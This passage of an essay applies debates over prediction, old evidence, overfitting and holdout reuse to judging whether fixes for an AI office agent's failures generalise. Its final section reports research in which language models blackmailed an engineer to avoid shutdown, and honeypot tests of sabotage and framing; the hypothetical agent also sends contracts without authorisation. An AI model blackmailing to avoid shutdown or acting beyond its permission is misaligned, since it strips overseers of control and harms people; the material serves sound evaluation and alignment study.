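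The dispute is unresolved. Mendeleev's table predicted new elements and also organized much of the chemistry already known, and Douglas and Magnus point out that when both kinds of success occur together, it is hard to tell which one impressed people. The comparison with the coin is also doubtful. Howson and Allan Franklin analyzed Maher's two coin-callers but thought that their analysis did not apply to Mendeleev. One important difference is that nobody can see a reason behind an irregular series of tosses, whereas chemists could study the table and judge whether its pattern was real. Their position was closer to that of a reviewer who can read the approval rule than to that of one who has only the test results.

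### The temptation to improve a result

Pekka Syrjänen, in a *Synthese* article that Rubin introduces, asks again whether data confirm a theory better when the theory was not designed to fit them. Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own, because scientists who have made a prediction want it to come true and so have a reason to invent or distort data. Scientists who collected their data before they had a hypothesis could not have been trying to make the data fit it, and they can adjust the hypothesis instead.

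People can distort results without meaning to. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered N-rays, a new kind of radiation that made electric sparks slightly brighter. N-rays do not exist, but more than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect, and at least some of them probably believed what they reported. An engineer who expects a mitigation to work might similarly judge in the agent's favour when it is unclear whether the user had authorised an action.

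Dellsén uses a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence, which Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965. It averages the probability of the claim if the reported data are right and its probability if they are wrong, weighted by how probable each possibility is:

new probability of claim = (probability of claim if data are right × probability that data are right) + (probability of claim if data are wrong × probability that data are wrong)

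Suppose the developers report success on all 5 unread failures. If the report is right, the probability of a general fix is 0.93. If it is wrong, the probability is 0, because the earlier calculation assumed that a general fix would pass every case. A reviewer who is 90% sure the report is right should therefore put the probability of a general fix at about 0.84, and one who is 70% sure should put it at about 0.65.

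The 40 original failures have the advantage that Dellsén describes. The developers recorded them before they had a mitigation to defend, and they had little reason to invent evidence that their own product misbehaves. The failures are therefore trustworthy support for a diagnosis, such as that the agent acts without asking. The 35 passes lack this advantage, even though they come from tasks that the developers used in design. The developers produced them after building the mitigation, when they wanted it to succeed on these tasks as much as on the unread ones.

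Dellsén accepts that prediction has advantages too. Accommodation is better when we know how reliable a method is but doubt the data, and prediction is better when we trust the data but not the method. Usually we are unsure of both and have no obvious way to tell which advantage is larger. He suggests this is why scientists often don't prefer prediction, and concludes that they might as well treat prediction and accommodation as equal for most practical purposes.

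That conclusion seems premature for the office agent, because a reviewer can control the data. Dellsén concedes that the advantage he describes practically disappears for someone who gathered the data herself. If the reviewer keeps the 5 unread failures from the start, tests the finished mitigation on them and judges the results, she no longer has to trust the developers' report or their word that nobody had read the cases. She can still learn something about their method from a success.

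## Where the views part: what to treat as already known

Everyone on the team already knows about 35 of the failures, so only the 5 unread ones can still surprise a reviewer who keeps them to herself. This raises a difficulty for Bayesians, because if support is a change in a claim's probability, evidence that everyone already knows seems to provide none. Clark Glymour's *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980) made this an objection to the whole Bayesian approach, and philosophers now call it the *problem of old evidence*.

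### Glymour's derivation

If someone is certain of a fact, its probability for her is 1. It is also 1 on the assumption that a given theory is true, because she is certain of the fact either way. Bayes' rule then gives:

probability of evidence = 1, and probability of evidence if the theory is true = 1

new probability of theory = prior probability × 1 ÷ 1 = prior probability

So a fact that scientists already know could never support a new theory. Glymour thought this absurd, because scientists argue from old facts all the time. Copernicus relied on centuries of astronomers' observations, Newton argued for gravitation from laws that Kepler had already published, and Einstein used the excess motion of Mercury's perihelion.

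Pointing out that nobody is ever completely certain hardly helps. If a physicist is 99% sure of the fact and gives a theory that implies it a prior of 0.30, learning the fact for certain raises the theory's probability only to 0.303.

Sprenger (2014), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, separates two problems. The *static* problem is why a fact still counts as a reason for a theory long after everyone has taken it into account. For example, a year after the release everyone at the company knows about the 35 passes, yet people still cite them as a reason to trust the mitigation. The *dynamic* problem is why someone's confidence in a theory rises when he discovers that it accounts for a fact he already knew. This could happen to an engineer who realises that a single mechanism would explain all 35 failures.

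### Imagining that one did not know

Howson originally replied that a fact's support for a hypothesis depends on how much someone's confidence in the hypothesis would change if she did not yet know the fact and then learned it. This works well for coin tosses. If a coin lands heads twice in three tosses, we ask how probable, on each hypothesis about the coin, that result was before the tosses.

Glymour objected that there is no such earlier time in the case of Mercury's orbit. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the excess in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890. Both relied on an approximation that might have produced the whole excess by mistake. Eric Doolittle removed that doubt in 1912 by reaching nearly the same figure as Newcomb with a different method. Confidence in the excess grew over decades, so it is unclear which earlier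 degree of belief we should use.

It is also unclear what else to remove. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, points out that someone who is certain of the excess is also certain of "either Mercury's orbit has this excess or it rained in Paris yesterday". Once we delete the excess, we need a new probability for that statement too. We would also have to delete the results of any experiments prompted by the excess. Going back to 1859, when Le Verrier recognised it, would remove those results but leave us with beliefs very unlike Einstein's in 1915. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, quote Ellery Eells's further objection that people might never have thought of the theory without the fact. Knowing the fact might even have saved the scientist's life, in which case he would have no beliefs at all without it.

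The newest criticism, *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas* (2025), also questions whether anyone can work out the imagined background or the probabilities that go with it. It recommends dropping the idea that evidence confirms a theory only if it raises the theory's probability.

By 2017, in *Putting on the Garber Style*, Howson had moved to an older form of Bayesianism, in which a probability measures how plausible one statement is in the light of others, rather than anybody's actual degree of belief. We can therefore leave the fact out of the statements we take as given. General relativity predicts 43 seconds of arc a century, and Howson takes the observed figure to be 45, give or take 5. A figure like that is extremely improbable on Newtonian theory, so the likelihood ratio in favour of general relativity is enormous, regardless of when the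 astronomers made their measurements.

However, this method needs prior probabilities that do not depend on anyone's opinion, and philosophers have never agreed on how to obtain them. Howson admits that a large likelihood ratio is not enough. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times. A hypothesis that states the exact proportion of heads observed, and adds that the moon is mostly green cheese, makes that proportion certain. The likelihood ratio therefore hugely favors it over the hypothesis of a fair coin, and only its extremely low prior counts against it. For general relativity, Howson thinks it is enough that physicists took the theory seriously, because the ratio is so large that the exact prior hardly matters.

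*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) also denies that old evidence was ever a real problem for Bayesian analysis. But it warns that people who overfit a theory to old evidence may overestimate how probable the theory makes that evidence. A developer could easily make this mistake when explaining failures he has been reading for a month.

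It is easier to imagine not knowing the evidence in the office agent case than in the Mercury case. All 40 failures came from one simulation run, so there is a definite time before anyone knew about them, as there is with a coin. The company can also consult a real person who doesn't know the results, by describing the competing explanations to a colleague who has not seen the logs and asking how probable each would make various kinds of failure. The colleague will know some things that depend on the failures, since without them there would be no mitigation to discuss, but he can give likelihoods that the results have not influenced.

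### Learning what a theory explains

Daniel Garber gave a different reply in 1983, developing an idea that Glymour had discussed. Einstein already knew about Mercury's orbit in 1915, but he did not yet know that his theory implied it. Garber proposed that discovering this implication was what raised the probability of the theory.

This requires changing the standard Bayesian picture, in which a rational person gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Such a person would have known from the start what the theory implied, so they could not discover it later. Garber relaxed this requirement and proved that learning an implication *can* raise a theory's probability, but he did not say when it does.

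Richard Jeffrey tried to fill this gap. He assumed that a theory does not become less probable when we learn that it has some definite implication about a known fact, whether or not the implication is correct. Suppose we think the theory is equally likely to imply the fact or contradict it. If it contradicts the fact, its probability falls to zero, so on Jeffrey's assumption its probability must at least double if it implies the fact. That is impossible for a theory whose probability began above 0.5. Sprenger asks why probable theories should be unable to gain support in this way.

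Howson's objection is more basic. He finds it bizarre that a truth of logic or mathematics, such as the fact that a theory implies some observation, should confirm a theory about the world. Physicists said that Mercury's motion confirmed general relativity, not that deriving the motion from the theory did. The derivation made them more confident, but a drug might do the same, and nobody would call the drug evidence. I think the analogy is unfair to Garber, because a derivation gives a physicist a reason for confidence and a drug does not, but Howson is right that the derivation would do little to support the theory if the planet moved differently.

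In 2015, Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced implication with explanation and also considered whether the theory's best rival explains the fact. They assume that the theory is more probable if it alone explains the fact than if only the rival does or neither does. They also assume that if both explain it, the theory is more probable than if only the rival does, and at least as probable as if neither does. It follows that learning that the theory explains the fact makes the theory more probable.

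Eva and Hartmann found that these conditions don't rule out a theory having a probability of 0.9 if it and its rival both explain the fact but only 0.5 if it alone does, so learning that the rival fails could count against the theory. Their own proposal assumes only that a theory is more probable if it is the *only* available hypothesis that adequately accounts for the fact than if it is not. As scientists become more confident that no other available hypothesis accounts for the fact, they become more confident in the theory. This fits the case of Mercury, where Le Verrier's planet Vulcan was no longer a serious rival explanation by 1915. But the proposal makes a theory's support depend on which alternatives people have thought of.

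Sprenger combines Garber's idea with Howson's. He considers a scientist who understands the theories but does not know all the observations, and gives conditions under which learning that a theory explains a fact would raise her probability for the theory. One condition is that if a hypothesis is false, learning that it implies a fact doesn't change the probability of that fact. For example, if Steven has cancelled his ski trip, his remark that he would have bought a new jacket for it doesn't change the chance that he will buy one.

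Pregel replies that Einstein already knew about Mercury when he made his discovery, so a result about someone who does not know cannot explain why *his* confidence rose. And if we are willing to imagine not having the evidence, Howson's first reply already removes the difficulty. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, calls both Sprenger's solution and Hartmann and Fitelson's either unsound or under-motivated. Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, looks for an answer in how a person's beliefs divide into separate fragments.

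For mitigations, the most useful part of Sprenger's paper is a remark near the end. If someone adjusts a theory until it explains a known fact, the final version was certain to explain that fact, so discovering that it does adds no support. If the discovery is a surprise, it does add support, and more so the greater the surprise.

### Three meanings of background knowledge

Philosophers outside the Bayesian tradition had already faced a similar question. In a 1974 survey that Worrall discusses, Alan Musgrave considered accounts on which facts in background knowledge cannot support a theory. He found three definitions of background knowledge: everything science knew when someone proposed the theory, only the facts used to construct the theory, or whatever the theory's best current rival already implies.

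General relativity shows how much these differ. It accounts for the advance of Mercury's perihelion and also for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow shift caused by a wobble of the earth's axis. Newtonian theory explains the precession equally well.

| What belongs to the background | Does Mercury's perihelion support general relativity? | Does the precession of the equinoxes? |
|---|---|---|
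| Everything known at the time | No | No |
| What Einstein used | Yes, if he did not use it | Yes, if he did not use it |
| What Newtonian theory implies | Yes | No |

The difference between knowing about evidence and using it matters here. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) notes that Einstein knew of Mercury's excess precession in 1907, years before he had the theory of general relativity.

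Musgrave preferred the version based on the best rival. Worrall objects that on this version the precession supported Newton's theory in 1900 but stopped supporting it once Einstein's theory appeared, although neither Newton's theory nor the earth's motion had changed. Comparing each theory with the rival it faced when it was new is no better, because the precession then supports Newton's theory but not Einstein's. Worrall concludes that the precession supports both theories but gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

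That seems right. Musgrave's preferred version still works as an account of how to choose between two theories, even if it fails as an account of support. When both theories imply a fact, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so a Bayesian would agree that the fact doesn't favor either one.

### A failure in the log and a pass on the rerun

In the office example, the failure log and the rerun are different pieces of evidence. The log records that the original agent emailed a draft contract to a client, which the developers knew before they had a mitigation. They did not know whether the agent *with* the mitigation would send the contract, and could find out only by running the task again. Before the last rerun, a developer might have given the new version a 40% chance of getting through all 35 tasks. He did not already know the result, so Glymour's derivation does not apply to it.

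But a new result can still be weak evidence. After so many revisions, the passes don't show whether the mitigation is a general fix or a narrow patch. Because the result is new, it avoids Glymour's objection, but not Giere's, which concerned the procedure.

Musgrave's three versions treat the rerun differently. If the background is everything the developers knew when they finished the mitigation, it includes the 40 failures but not the final passes. If the background is what they used, it includes the 35 failures and every earlier rerun that led to a revision. The final rerun is harder to place because it did not change the mitigation but was the reason the developers stopped changing it.

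If the background is what the best rival implies, someone has to name the rival. The 35 passes support the approval rule over leaving the agent unchanged, provided that the failures recur reliably. They don't support it over the list of blocked actions, because the list would pass the same tasks. If a release note gives only "35 out of 35", readers have to choose the comparison themselves, and most will probably think of the unchanged agent.

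### One mechanism for 35 failures

Suppose an engineer notices that on long tasks, the agent summarizes the user's request and works from the summary. The summaries leave out limits such as "only proofread". She checks the 35 failures and finds that these omissions would explain all of them.

She already knew about the failures. On Garber's account, she has now learned how they are connected to a hypothesis about the agent, and this can make the hypothesis more probable. Eva and Hartmann would add that it matters whether anything else explains the failures. Suppose she gives the summary hypothesis a probability of 0.8 if it is the only adequate explanation and 0.3 if it is not. She initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it is the only one, so her overall probability is 0.40. She then finds that the main alternative, that the agent misjudges who owns a file, leaves half the failures unexplained.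 If she is now 90% sure that no other explanation is adequate, the probability of the summary hypothesis rises to 0.75.

How she arrived at the hypothesis still matters. If 3 failures suggested it and she then found that the other 32 fit, the hypothesis had a real chance of failing. If she instead widened it repeatedly, first to include limits that the agent kept but misread and then limits that it read but forgot, Sprenger's remark applies and the perfect coverage adds no support.

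A reader can partly judge from a hypothesis's length whether it was fitted to the data. The LessWrong page *problem of old evidence* describes a proposal to judge theories by how briefly one can state them, since a short theory cannot encode the data it is supposed to explain. "The summaries drop the limits" is too short to encode much detail about 35 office tasks, but a version with a dozen qualifications could encode more.

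The engineer can also check the saved summaries. If she is right, the summaries should omit the user's limit in the 35 failed tasks and include it in most of the 960 successful tasks where the user set one. The agent wrote these summaries before she had the hypothesis, but if nobody has read them, their contents are not old evidence for anyone, so she can use them to test the hypothesis without a new run.

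Even if the hypothesis passes, it is a claim about why the agent failed, not about whether a mitigation works. It suggests copying the user's limits into every summary, but the agent might ignore them there too. Only running the agent with that change would show whether it obeys them.

### Keeping a dated record

Most of these disagreements would matter less if the developers kept a dated record of what they knew and what they used. It would show when each person looked at each failure, what changed in each version of the mitigation and why, and how every rerun went, including the bad ones. Before each run, someone would write down how likely a perfect score would be if the mitigation were a general fix, and how likely if it were a narrow patch. The record would also list the rival explanations and mitigations the team was considering at the time.

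A reviewer could then apply whichever standard she accepts. She could use the dates to see what the team knew, the reasons for each change to see what evidence they used, and the named rivals to see what to compare the mitigation with. The written forecasts would give her likelihoods from before the result, so she would not have to imagine what people would have believed without knowing it.

She could not tell from the record whether the developers *needed* a failure that they used, which is what matters to Worrall. It would also leave out a failure that one developer described to another in conversation. But it would be a much better source than philosophers have for Einstein, whose use of Mercury's orbit they are still trying to reconstruct from his letters.

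## Where the views part: how far reuse spoils a test

Suppose the developers' record shows that the twentieth version of the mitigation was the first to pass every task. The four views disagree about why this matters, but a reviewer also needs to know how much it matters. That perfect score might be nearly as strong evidence as one on the first attempt, or it might be almost no evidence at all. The damage statisticians calculate in simple cases is worse than the damage machine-learning researchers have measured in a few real ones.

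### Two remedies for overfitting

The risk of overfitting grows with the freedom to adjust a formula, because the formula can then match more of the noise in the data, meaning variation that will not repeat. Steele and Werndl illustrate this with six measurements of a quantity z and two formulas:

z = ax + by + c

z = ax + c

The first formula includes the second, since b can be zero, so it always fits at least as well. To find out whether the extra number is worth having, a statistician can penalise flexibility. Hirotugu Akaike showed in 1973 how to estimate the accuracy of a formula's predictions for new data from the same source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his score as:

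score = log-likelihood of the best-fitting version − number of adjustable numbers

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the data under the best-fitting version. Higher scores are better, and each adjustable number lowers the score by one point.

The other remedy is cross-validation. The statistician leaves out one measurement, fits each formula to the other five, and checks how far off its prediction is for the one she left out. She repeats this until she has left out each measurement once. When she leaves out the last one, the first formula is off by 32 and the second by about 16.

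| | z = ax + by + c | z = ax + c |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error on all six measurements | 84.8 | 86.3 |
| Log-likelihood of the best fit | −21.84 | −21.89 |
| Adjustable numbers | 3 | 2 |
| Akaike's score | −24.84 | −23.89 |
| Average error on a left-out measurement | 19.0 | 13.8 |

The simpler formula wins on both remedies, although it fits slightly worse. (For so small a sample, Steele and Werndl use a corrected score that raises the penalties from 3 and 2 to 9 and 4, so the simpler formula wins by more.)

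Both remedies use the data twice. After cross-validation, the statistician fits the winning formula to all six measurements, and Akaike's score comes from the same data used to set the formula's numbers. Steele and Werndl conclude that these methods keep a special role for fresh data but do not support a ban on double use. Cross-validation checks each prediction against a measurement left out of the fit that produced it, and Akaike's penalty compensates for having no such measurement.

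For the office agent, each exception in a handwritten approval rule is roughly like an adjustable number, so a reviewer can count the exceptions and be suspicious of a rule with twenty. Counting doesn't help if the mitigation is further training. A language model has billions of weights and there are only 35 failures, so the corrected score has no sensible value. The number of weights may also be a poor guide to the risk of overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses Mikhail Belkin's point that a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. This is puzzling only if one expects simpler models to do better on new cases. Redefining overfitting could remove the puzzle, but *What is overfitting* warns against discarding the old intuition lightly.

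Cross-validation still works for training. The developers could divide the 35 failures into five groups of seven instead of splitting them once into 20 and 15. They could then train five copies of the agent, each on a different set of four groups, test each copy on the remaining group, and release a version trained on all 35. The test would probably underrate that version a little, because each copy learned from only 28 failures. A handwritten rule is harder to check this way, because people who have read all 35 failures cannot write a rule as if they had read only 28.

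### The predictor and the accommodator

Overfitting may also explain why the preference for prediction is partly right. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that fitting a theory to known data is a bad method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting.

They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from the first part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator has all the data from the start and builds her theory to fit them. They ask whether we should expect Penny's theory to predict future data better than Annie's.

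If both propose the same theory, the answer is clearly no. If their theories differ but we can calculate and compare their Akaike scores, the answer depends on the scores, and knowing who predicted what adds nothing. But if we know neither the theories nor how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit the first part of the data, because a theory fitted to the noise in that part would probably have done badly on the second. Annie's good fit gives us no such evidence. She may still have the better theory, because having more data to work with is an advantage if she took care not to overfit them.

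A readable approval rule is like the case where we can calculate the scores, and a retrained agent is closer to the case where we know only that Penny predicted and Annie did not. Hitchcock and Sober do not say how often each case arises in science.

### Choosing the best of twenty

A team can get a misleading fit without adjusting anything, just by choosing. Suppose the developers prepare twenty mitigations, all useless, so that the agent still fails on 4% of tasks with any of them. They try each on 100 tasks and keep the one with the fewest failures. If failures are independent, the probability that a given mitigation shows none is:

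0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017

The probability that at least one of the twenty shows none is:

1 − (1 − 0.017)²⁰ ≈ 0.29

A useless mitigation should show about four failures, but the best of twenty useless mitigations has a 0.84 probability of showing at most one. Someone who sees only the best score will think the mitigation removed most of the problem. In Mayo's terms, a score of zero failures for the best of twenty has a severity of about 0.71, compared with 0.98 if the developers had tried only one mitigation.

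These figures assume that the twenty results are independent. They might not be, because all twenty mitigations are tested on the same 100 tasks. If the agent always fails the same four tasks, it will still fail them with any useless mitigation, so trying twenty such mitigations gives no better chance of a perfect score than trying one.

The developers can correct for picking the best mitigation if they know how many they tried. With 147 tasks instead of 100, the chance that any of the twenty gets a perfect score by luck falls to just under 5%. They can also test the chosen mitigation on 100 new tasks. If it is useless, its chance of passing them all is 0.017 again, no matter how many others it beat.

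### Tuning climate models

Climate scientists face a version of this problem that they cannot solve by running more tests. Their models include quantities that physics does not fix precisely, such as the effect of aerosols, small airborne particles that come partly from industry and cool the climate overall. Modellers often tune, or calibrate, such a quantity by choosing the value that makes the model best match observed temperatures. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took the view that a model's agreement with an observation cannot build confidence in the model if modellers tuned it to that observation.

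Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration and Confirmation*, argue that this is wrong as a general rule. One of their examples is a 2002 study in which Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann compared two groups of models with the temperature record of the past two and a half centuries. One group included both human and natural influences on the climate, and the other only human ones. Harvey and Kaufmann varied the aerosol effect from 0 to −3, as well as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. All the versions that matched the record well came from the first group and had an aerosol effect between 0 and −1.5. So the same temperatures narrowed down the aerosol effect and supported the models with natural influences over those without.

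Tuning data can also favour one model when two fit equally well. Suppose one model matches the record only if aerosols have an effect that physicists already consider unlikely, while the other matches it with a plausible effect. For a Bayesian, the record then supports the second model, because the versions of it that match the record had higher prior probabilities.

Steele and Werndl do recognise updating twice on the same evidence as a real form of double-counting. They compare it to a detective suspecting a rich visitor because of an earring at the crime scene, then becoming even more suspicious because of the same earring. If the earring has a likelihood ratio of 3, he has multiplied his odds by 9 instead of 3. A developer makes the same mistake if she becomes optimistic about a mitigation because it passed the 35 tasks, then uses that optimism as her prior when she updates on the same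 passes.

In their later article, Steele and Werndl discuss a 2007 study of humidity by Katharine Willett and colleagues. Using observations from 1973 to 2003, Willett's team estimated how strongly humidity had responded to human and to natural influences. Neither estimate was compatible with zero, so the team concluded that natural influences alone could not explain the trend. They used all their data both to make the two estimates and to reject the simpler model, which included only natural influences, and they did not penalize the fuller model for its extra parameter. Steele and Werndl think cross-validation would probably have given the same result, because there were many observations and only one extra parameter.

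The philosopher Mathias Frisch rejects both the ban and the claim that tuning is just ordinary hypothesis testing. In *Model Tuning and Predictivism* (2014), he defends a weak predictivism and counts model tuning among the cases in which prediction has the advantage. In another article, Steele and Werndl explain that climate scientists are suspicious of tuning because modellers may choose a value that compensates for errors elsewhere in the model. For example, a model might exaggerate both the warming from carbon dioxide and the cooling from aerosols. The two errors could cancel out over the twentieth century, but the model would predict too much warming if the air became cleaner. A failed prediction might reveal this problem when a good match with the past would not.

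Frisch's position translates into the Bayesian terms that Steele and Werndl use. If a sound model and a model with cancelling errors would both match the record after tuning, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, though the match may still count against a third model that could not fit the record however it was tuned. Steele and Werndl are right that there should be no general ban on using the same data for tuning and confirmation, but the possibility of cancelling errors is a good reason to expect many tuned fits to be weak evidence.

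The more closely modellers tune a climate model to the temperature record, the less its match with that record supports the model. RealClimate (2016), a blog on climate science, disputed a claim that nearly every model had been calibrated precisely to the twentieth-century record. In one large international set of simulations, the warming from 1900 to 1999 ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C, which RealClimate considered far too wide a range to result from precise tuning. If so, tuning did not guarantee that a model would reproduce the century's warming, and a model that reproduced it deserves some credit.

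### Using up a held-out test

In the earlier example, the developers prepared all twenty mitigations before testing any. In practice, a team usually tests one version, looks at the score, and decides what to try next. If the team does this with a held-out test, the test gradually stops being held out, even if nobody reads the tasks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls this adaptive reuse. It happens, for instance, when researchers use a held-out set to choose a model's settings or to decide when to stop training.

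The danger of reusing a test depends on how much the team learns each time. Suppose there are 300 held-out tasks. A useless mitigation that leaves the failure rate at 4% passes them all with probability 0.96³⁰⁰, or about 0.000005. If the team learns only whether each mitigation passed, and stops at the first pass, then all it can have learned before its twentieth attempt is that the first nineteen did not pass. There are therefore only twenty mitigations it could have submitted, as if it had listed them in advance. The chance that a useless one passes is at most 20 × 0.000005, or 0.0001.

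If the team instead learns the exact number of failures, each test has 301 possible results, and the team might respond differently to each. By the third attempt it could have arrived at any of 301², or about 90,000, mitigations. The chance that a useless one passes on that attempt could be as high as 0.43, and from the fourth attempt the calculation puts no limit on that chance. A team is unlikely to reach this worst case unless it sets out to exploit the scores, but it shows why a test stays reliable for many more attempts when the team learns only whether the mitigation passed. The failed tasks become design evidence as soon as someone reads them.

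Dwork and colleagues apply the same reasoning in their *Thresholdout* method. The analyst can use her own data freely but can access the held-out set only through a program. In the office example, the developers would measure the agent's failure rate on their own tasks, and the program would compare it with the rate on the held-out tasks. If the two rates are close, the program reports only that. Otherwise, it returns the held-out rate with random noise added, so that no single task can have much effect on what the developers see.

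The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of times the developers overfit is at most proportional to the square of that size. They can ask a great many questions as long as their own measurements are accurate, but each time they overfit, Thresholdout has to reveal more about the held-out set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions a related method, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, that keeps the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions accurate as competitors submit repeated entries.

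Thresholdout's guarantee assumes that the held-out tasks are drawn independently from the same source as the tasks the team cares about. It therefore applies to the new-tests claim but not to the real-use claim.

### New photographs for old benchmarks

Researchers in image recognition had been reusing tests for years without any such protection, comparing models on the same few collections of labelled photographs and building on whatever scored best. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) measured the effect by making a new test set for one of these collections, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new photographs was 4% to 10% lower across a wide range of models.

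The theory predicts damage like this, but if reuse had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came out of the longest history of selection on the old photographs. Instead, the more recent and more accurate models lost less.

A second study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), added a new test set for ImageNet, a larger collection, and found another significant drop in accuracy. But the models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new photographs as on the old ones, and each percentage point of improvement on the old test went with more than a point on the new one. The study suggests that the new photographs were slightly harder and that even this small difference lowered the models' accuracy.

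So nearly a decade of reuse seems to have done little harm to these tests as a way of comparing models. Perhaps the researchers mostly used the scores to choose between ideas that were good for other reasons, rather than exploiting the scores as the worst case assumes.

This gives only limited reassurance to developers of a mitigation, who usually need to know a failure rate and not just which of two versions is better. A drop of four percentage points leaves the order of image classifiers intact, but an agent whose failure rate rose from 1% to 5% would be worse than the agent with no mitigation. The new photographs also came from a careful attempt to repeat the original procedure, so they differ from the originals much less than real offices will differ from the simulator. Developers who revise a mitigation to remove particular failures also fit it to the test far more directly than researchers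 who compare overall scores.

### Test items in the training data

Those studies concerned models that learned from one set of photographs and were tested on another. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. If someone posts a test online, perhaps with the answers, it can end up in the training data of later models. Those models may then do well on the test because they were trained on it.

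This kind of leak can spoil even the first run of a test, regardless of how often the test is used, because the model has learned from the tasks themselves. A perfect record of the developers' revisions would not reveal the leak, and protecting the scores, as Thresholdout does, would not help.

Suppose the company publishes its 300 held-out tasks with notes on what the agent should have done, and half of these tasks, with their notes, end up in the training data for the next version of the underlying language model. If the agent no longer fails on any task it has seen but still fails on 4% of unfamiliar ones, it will fail on about 6 of the 300 instead of 12. The developers would probably think their latest mitigation had halved the failure rate. They could avoid this mistake by running the new version both with and without the mitigation, since the leak would help it in both cases.

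To look for a leak, they could compare the agent's results on tasks published before and after the training data was collected. Better results on the older tasks would suggest a leak but not prove one, because the newer tasks might be harder, as the new photographs seem to have been.

### Measuring how fast a test wears out

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) calculates an upper limit on Thresholdout's error from the size of the held-out set, the amount of noise, the threshold for calling two results close, and the number of answers that may draw on the held-out set. The image benchmarks suggest that the actual damage can be much smaller than the worst case, so a team that wants to know how fast reuse spoils its own test has to measure it.

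The team could do this by keeping a copy of the first version of the mitigation, from before anyone had seen a score on the held-out tasks. After twenty revisions, the team would draw 300 new tasks from the simulator and run the first and twentieth versions on both the old and new tasks. Suppose the first version fails on 4% of the old tasks and 6% of the new ones. Reuse cannot explain that difference, because the developers made the first version before anyone had used the old tasks. Unless the difference is due to chance, the new tasks must be about one and a half times as hard.

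If the twentieth version fails on 1% of the old tasks, it should therefore fail on about 1.5% of the new ones, which is 4 or 5 failures in 300. If it fails on 15 instead, reuse has probably made the old score too good. This assumes the new tasks are harder for both versions in the same proportion, which may not be true if the mitigation changed which tasks are hard for the agent. The team could repeat the comparison after forty and sixty revisions to see how fast the gap grows and decide when to replace the test.

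Drawing a new sample is practical when a simulator can produce new tasks on demand. When a test consists of rare incidents from real use, there may be no second sample to draw, and the developers can only limit the number of runs and how much each one reveals.

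## Whether AI mitigations work on failures they were not built from

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put language models from several developers into fictional company scenarios in which the models learned that they were about to be shut down. Some models blackmailed an engineer to prevent the shutdown. Anthropic's researchers then tried two ways to mitigate such failures in the company's own models. One was to train the models on cases like the recorded ones until the failures stopped. The other was to train them on something quite different and see whether the failures stopped anyway.

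### Training close to the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured misbehavior with three *honeypot* tests, which give a model both an opportunity and a reason to misbehave. In these tests, the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well, totaling about 30 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Training on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%, although every one showed a model declining an opportunity to misbehave much like those in the tests.

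They then kept the same kind of scenario but improved the responses by giving the model extra instructions while it generated transcripts, such as being open about its uncertainty and respecting established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The model still declined to misbehave, but explained its reasons more often. Training on transcripts made with the best set of instructions lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

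The training scenarios were not the test scenarios themselves, so these results support the new-tests claim for tests of nearly the same kind. But Kutasov and colleagues report that training close to the test did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated assessment covering a wider range of misbehaviour. They consider such training risky because it can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on these scenarios, almost never blackmails anyone in the tests, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaves far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. (The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only weak evidence about the training.)

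### Advice, principles and stories

In the most efficient training data, a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight asks the assistant for advice. The assistant answers in line with Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. None of the scenarios involve an AI being tempted. Three million tokens of this advice lowered the honeypot rate about as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also showed the least misaligned behaviour overall among the models that the researchers compared on the broader assessment.

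In the office example, this would be like training the agent to advise an employee tempted to send a contract without her manager's approval, and then finding that the agent itself stops sending contracts without approval.

The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, training on a different subject only lowered the misalignment rate from 22% to 19%. They also produced the advice and the honeypot responses in different ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from training on a subject different from the test's.

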